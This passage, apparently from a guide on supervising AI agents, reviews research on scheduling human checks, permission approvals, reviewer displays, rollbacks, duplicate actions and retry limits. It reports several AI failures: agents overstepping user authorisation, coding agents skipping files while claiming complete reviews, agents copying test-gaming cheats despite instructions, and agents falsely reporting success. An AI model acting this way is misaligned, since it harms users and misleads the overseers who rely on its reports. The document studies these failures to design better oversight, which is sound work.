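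The paper's example has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. We can ignore the time for explaining corrections because the expected number of corrections is the same under every schedule.

If the user has confirmed four steps, only the final check remains. It takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, which adds one unit of diagnosis and one of redoing before the user checks again:

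$$V_4 = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 1 + V_4), \quad\text{so}\quad V_4 \approx 1.53.$$

With three steps confirmed, the user can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 3.06 units, while waiting gives 2.39, so it is better to wait. Continuing backwards gives the whole schedule:

| Steps confirmed so far | Best place for the next check | Expected time remaining |
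|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The user checks after the two least reliable steps, then leaves the agent alone until the end. If step 2 is wrong, only step 1 is confirmed, so the next check comes after step 3. The best schedule takes 16% less time than checking every step (8.96 units) and 22% less than checking only at the end (9.68 units). The exact position of the first check matters less, since moving it from after step 2 to after step 1 raises the expected time only to 7.77 units.

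### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent on 8-step shopping tasks, 12-step image editing tasks and the 16-step cooking game. Each person tried both schedules in all three domains, and the error came at the same point under both.

The model's schedule reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most said the extra checks didn't disrupt their work.

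Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early in the run and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Most of the time saved came from waiting less for the agent. Diagnosis took only about 22 seconds per task on average, so the 17% reduction in diagnosis time saved roughly four seconds. Confirmation took longer overall because there were more checks. The experiment therefore shows that people finished sooner, but not that they spent less time looking. Time spent looking may matter more to someone who does other work while the agent runs.

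The time lost to interruptions could also reverse the result. In one of the paper's simulations, a 16-step image-editing task, confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing a step takes ten. With a single check at the end and a success rate of 91% per step, diagnosis and repeated work would take less than three minutes on average. An extra check that disrupts the user's concentration for ten minutes would lose more time than it could save.

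Other features of the experiment probably make intermediate checks look better than they would be in practice. Every run in the main comparison contained an error, but at the model's success rates, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, extra checks only add time. In the model, agents never repair their own mistakes and users always judge correctly, but in five of the 40 trials with real agents, participants failed to identify an error.

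The simulated agent was also weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Its success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step came from earlier systems that completed only about a third of such tasks. When Zhou and colleagues raised the rate to 99% in the 16-step simulation, the best schedule was a single check at the end. Intermediate checks may still be worthwhile because people give better agents longer tasks. To decide, a team needs current success rates and a realistic estimate of the burden of each interruption.

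### Is frequent approval real review?

The model relies on people looking properly each time they are asked. Claude Code's permission requests, which ask the user to approve a command or edit before it runs, are a large test of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026.

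If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. A better test is to plant a request that a careful reviewer would reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, asking each to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

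The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and missed only six that they caught. Using both would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

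Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and developers protecting their own files may be more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, auto mode missed 17%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that it still let 11% of the planted commands through.

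Even so, a catch rate of 5% is too low to count as a check. Developers who review code carefully also don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

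People seem to pay attention when they are asked about the direction of the work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections probably ask for a different approach instead of correcting a fault, but the users must have read the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason developers gave for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% named a risky or destructive command.

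Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction. Many experienced users have therefore moved from approving actions to watching the work, though the data don't show how many errors they miss.

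Rules set in advance don't necessarily solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. Of the 148 excessive actions that then went ahead, participants had approved 133 themselves.

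People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, 20 percentage points more than the rule-writers did and far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The two studies used different people and actions, but 18 requests are also much easier to read than several hundred.

The evidence favours asking a person about a few decisions where their knowledge matters, such as how to interpret a request, what plan to follow or whether to change the scope. A person should also review high-stakes actions that need a check before they take effect, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Models and code can handle routine commands and decide when to ask a person for help. For example, auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

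A team can test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a request they should reject and recording whether anyone rejects it. The request must be harmless if someone approves it.

### What the reviewer should see

Better information also improves approval decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The agent has copied the raw invoices into the file, but a person couldn't tell this from the request, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

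The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
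| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. People took 33 seconds to review each request with the best display, twice as long as with the short description. At that rate, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so a team that wants such reviews has to ask for them less often. Half the requests were unsafe, so the participants also had more reason to stay alert than most users do.

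Suppose the online shop's agent has finished moving the orders and asks the data manager to approve the switch to the new database. The manager needs four things:

| Information | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "The migration is complete" | Every field of every order must match an independent conversion |
| Evidence | "All checks passed" | The comparison program's own output, showing 1.2 million orders compared and no mismatches |
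| Changes since the last check | A log of several hundred steps | The script now keeps both addresses for the 36,000 orders that had two |
| Consequence of approval | "Run the switch script?" | Customers will place new orders in the new database, and going back would mean moving those orders too |

**The criterion** should be in the user's original words where possible, so that the reviewer doesn't judge the work against a vague memory of the request. Any assumptions the agent made should be shown with it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

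As with a model judge, the evidence should come from the tools, not the agent's own account. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

A neat summary can make this problem worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, based on the agent's own record. In a test with 12 new participants, people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display). When they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this. Each tick should at least link to the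 test output or source behind it.

**Showing what changed since the last check** saves the reviewer from reading everything again. Participants in the same research asked to see how an updated plan differed from the previous one. Comparing the files before and after also reveals unrequested edits, which make developers feel they have to review everything after each correction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

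**A request for approval** should describe what will happen, not only the command that causes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a survey to recommend that requests also make clear whether the user can undo the action. If the action changes after the review, the approval should no longer count.

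The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, since an agent that is told only "no" may try the same thing another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. The data manager might approve the new database but move the switch to Sunday night, when few customers are ordering.

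## Responding when a check fails

The value of a check depends on the response when it fails. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, an agent responded to a sign of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out the responses that worked.

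The rule for choosing which steps to check assumed that catching an error prevents all of its harm. On that assumption, the schema check in the shop example saved an expected $4.20. If the response repairs only half of the errors that the check catches, the expected saving falls to $2.10.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | A passing fault, such as a test server that was down | An outside action may happen twice |
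| Give feedback and continue | A small fault that the agent can correct in place | The agent keeps the belief that caused the fault |
| Roll back | Damaged files or a long wrong turn | The agent loses sound work or repeats the error |
| Make a new plan | A wrong diagnosis or assumption | The new plan rests on the same assumption |
| Undo an outside effect by a further action | A double charge that the agent can refund | The refund may fail, and the customer was still charged twice |
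| Hand over to a person | Unclear instructions, or a decision beyond the agent's authority | The person needs time to understand the run |
| Stop | Repeated failure that nobody can explain | The task stays unfinished |

The choice depends on where the fault lies and whether its effects have left the agent's workspace. A sensible order is:

1. Pause outside actions and find out which ones have already taken effect. Until someone knows this, a retry may repeat them.
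2. If the fault lies in a tool or connection, retry the step.
3. If it lies in a single step, give feedback. If the step damaged files or later work depends on it, roll back to just before it.
4. If it lies in the plan, correct the plan first, then roll back to the last state that didn't depend on the mistake.
5. If it lies in the instructions or the acceptance criteria, or nobody can find it, hand over to a person. If no one is available, stop and keep the work that has passed.

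Any outside effect that is wrong also needs a further action to undo it, whichever of these steps applies.

In the timestamp example, suppose the agent assumes that the parser needs no change, and the gate rejects its patch. If the agent learns only that a test failed, it may keep rewriting the serializer. The feedback should include the evidence against the assumption, in this case a timestamp that the parser misread.

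### Feedback during a run

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested automatic feedback on SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. A program watched for three problems: skipping a stage such as testing, repeating a cycle of actions, and staying too long in one stage, such as taking five steps to look around without making an edit. If the agent skipped a stage or repeated a cycle, the program removed the latest step from its history and sent it a short message about the problem. If the agent only stayed too long in one stage, the program kept the step and added advice.

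The researchers chose 86 cases in which these problems had persisted over repeated runs:

| Model | Cases | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

Monitoring took less than ten milliseconds and needed no extra model calls. But the gain in solved cases, from about 9 to 19 in total, is probably overstated. Without feedback, a case counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it. An agent that solves a case 30% of the time would solve it twice in a row only 9% of the time, so this rule makes the baseline look worse than a single run would. The drop in steps doesn't have this problem because it is a comparison of averages. Simple feedback therefore seems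 a good way to end loops, but the evidence that it helps agents solve more tasks is weaker.

### What a rollback has to restore

Giving an agent feedback doesn't undo the damage it has already done. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's conversation and workspace files at every model call. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files to that point, then adds the note.

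They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After every rejected submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. A run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Response to a rejected submission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue with the feedback | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
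| Rewind files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewind both, without a note | 51.2% |

Two of the three incomplete rollbacks did worse than no rollback. If a rollback restores the agent's history but not the files, the history no longer matches what is on the disk. Without a note about what went wrong, the agent may make the same mistake again.

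In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately broken files. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. When it continued after this mistake, it never recovered their exact contents. Restarting restored the files but discarded the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The rewinding agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

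The tests were unusually favourable to rewinding. Few real tasks come with hidden tests that show which requirement failed, and many of the tested tasks involved operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding still came first, but by a smaller margin, completing 83.1% of tasks compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting.

Even a complete rollback fails if the restored state already contains the wrong plan, as it did in more than half of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. In that case, the note can help only if it identifies the bad assumption. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only workspace files and does not undo effects outside the workspace.

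### Outside actions that happen twice

After a rollback or a lost reply, an agent may not know whether a request went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as payments and email. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action only 0.5% of the time, because they looked up whether it had gone through before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it 56% of the time. The lookup found nothing, so the agent sent a new request, and both took effect.

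Without a limit on how late a request may arrive, an agent can't tell whether a request was lost or delayed, however often it checks, because the two look identical until the delayed one takes effect. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must eventually send another, so if the first is delayed long enough, the agent will send a duplicate. Waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs when every delay was 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84%.

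Unique identifiers, the request keys mentioned earlier, work better, as long as the first request and the retry carry the same one. When Li's services accepted identifiers on every action that needed them, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that sent the first request without an identifier or changed it for the retry. The agent's own report is not a safeguard, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a repeated action.

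An identifier prevents repeated actions only if the receiving service honours it. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries after a lost reply repeated the action in 53% of trials. Attaching identifiers to every request lowered the rate only to 45%, because six of the nine services ignored them. Preventing repeats also doesn't reveal whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a system with a log and identifiers prevented repeats but couldn't resolve uncertain outcomes without also comparing its log with the service's records.

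Suppose the shop's agent has to refund 80 dollars for an order. The software around the agent should handle the refund as follows:

1. Create an identifier from the order and the purpose of the payment, so that a reworded request gets the same one.
2. Write the identifier and the exact request to a log before sending anything. The log must be outside the saved state, or a rollback will erase it.
3. Record the service's reply.
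4. After a rollback or a lost reply, look for the refund in the log and ask the service about it. If it went through, skip it.
5. If the outcome is still unknown, send the original request again with the same identifier, provided the service honours identifiers. Otherwise, ask a person.

Handing over to a human is a good response to this kind of uncertainty. In Li's tests, agents repeated fewer actions when a service offered no way to look them up (13%) than when it did (28–31%), because they usually asked the operator instead of trusting an incomplete lookup. The simulated operator knew the true outcome, but a real one might have to call the bank to find out.

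*AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends making every step safe to repeat before adding saved states. This requires attaching identifiers to outside calls and using conditional writes, which change a record only if it is still in the expected state.

### Limits on retries

Liu and colleagues found an agent that tried to edit the same file 183 times, without success, until it ran out of money. A retry limit would have stopped it early at little risk, because each failed retry makes the next less likely to work. Suppose half of all failures are temporary faults that a retry fixes 60% of the time, and retrying never fixes the other half. The first retry works 30% of the time. If it fails, the second works 17% of the time, and if that fails, the third works 8% of the time. After two or three attempts,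 a different response is usually better.

The limit should count only failures that share the same reason, as in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, so that an agent making progress through a list of faults can continue. A rollback shouldn't reset the count.

### Rejected work that agents keep reading

A rejected attempt can still do harm if other agents can read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test and told agents to report any task that was impossible. A shared file showed each agent its teammates' earlier code and whether it had passed.

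When the file showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In a later experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that saw one of these cheats still went on to cheat. How many would have cheated anyway is uncertain. With an empty file, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

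Reversing an acceptance afterwards also gave limited protection. Adding a line that said an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A team should keep work out of the shared record until it has passed its check, though this limits how far other agents can work ahead while the check runs. Rejected work can go to an archive that only people can read. The evidence for this advice is indirect, because Vaid didn't test whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, agents did better when a rollback removed the failed attempt from their conversation, and errors in a model's history can lead to more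 errors.

Agents did much better with a note about the failure. The note should state which requirement the work failed and what to avoid, without including code that another agent could copy. If the test is wrong, someone should fix it. Saying in the note that the test was wrong cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

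### When the rejection is wrong

Responding to a false alarm can ruin work that was going well. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, on simulated household tasks. They continued each run twice from the same point, once as normal and once after making the agent look at its surroundings again.

| What the agent had last seen | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
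|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | 17 | 10 |
| Correct information | 2 | 6 |

The table covers 106 tasks. In a second group of 100, looking again had no net effect on runs that had correct information, so the average harm may be small. But even this mild response sometimes made a sound run go wrong.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to step in. It estimates the chance of success if left alone, $p_0$, and after the response, $p_1$. Among other conditions, it steps in only if

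$$(1-p_0)\,p_1 \ge 2\,p_0\,(1-p_1).$$

The left side is high when the run is likely to fail without help and succeed with it. The right side is high when help is likely to spoil a success, and the factor of 2 doubles the weight of that harm. If help would raise the chance of success from 70% to 75%, the left side is 0.225 and the right side is 0.35, so the program does not intervene. The program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% on new tasks and never interrupted a run with correct information.

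Frequent rejections can do more damage. When Zhuang and colleagues added a small model that could block any action as unsafe, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, although GPT-5.4 mini's barely changed. They didn't measure how many blocks were mistaken, and some were probably right. In one case, the small model stopped the agent from altering a reference file it had been told to leave alone.

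A second check is worthwhile when the response would discard a lot of work or the first verifier often raises false alarms. The earlier verifier catches 75% of faulty patches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If only 4 of 100 patches are faulty, about 24% of the patches it rejects are faulty. If a second verifier with the same rates and independent errors checks those rejected patches, about 70% of the ones it also rejects are faulty. But it also passes a quarter of the faulty patches that the first verifier caught, so when the two disagree, a test or a person should decide whether the patch passes.

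As with missed errors, a second verifier helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which counting votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments. Counting independent sources of evidence was equally safe but blocked only 0.9%. If the fix takes the agent only a step or two, it is usually more efficient to skip the second check, send the feedback and let the agent answer with evidence that its work was right.
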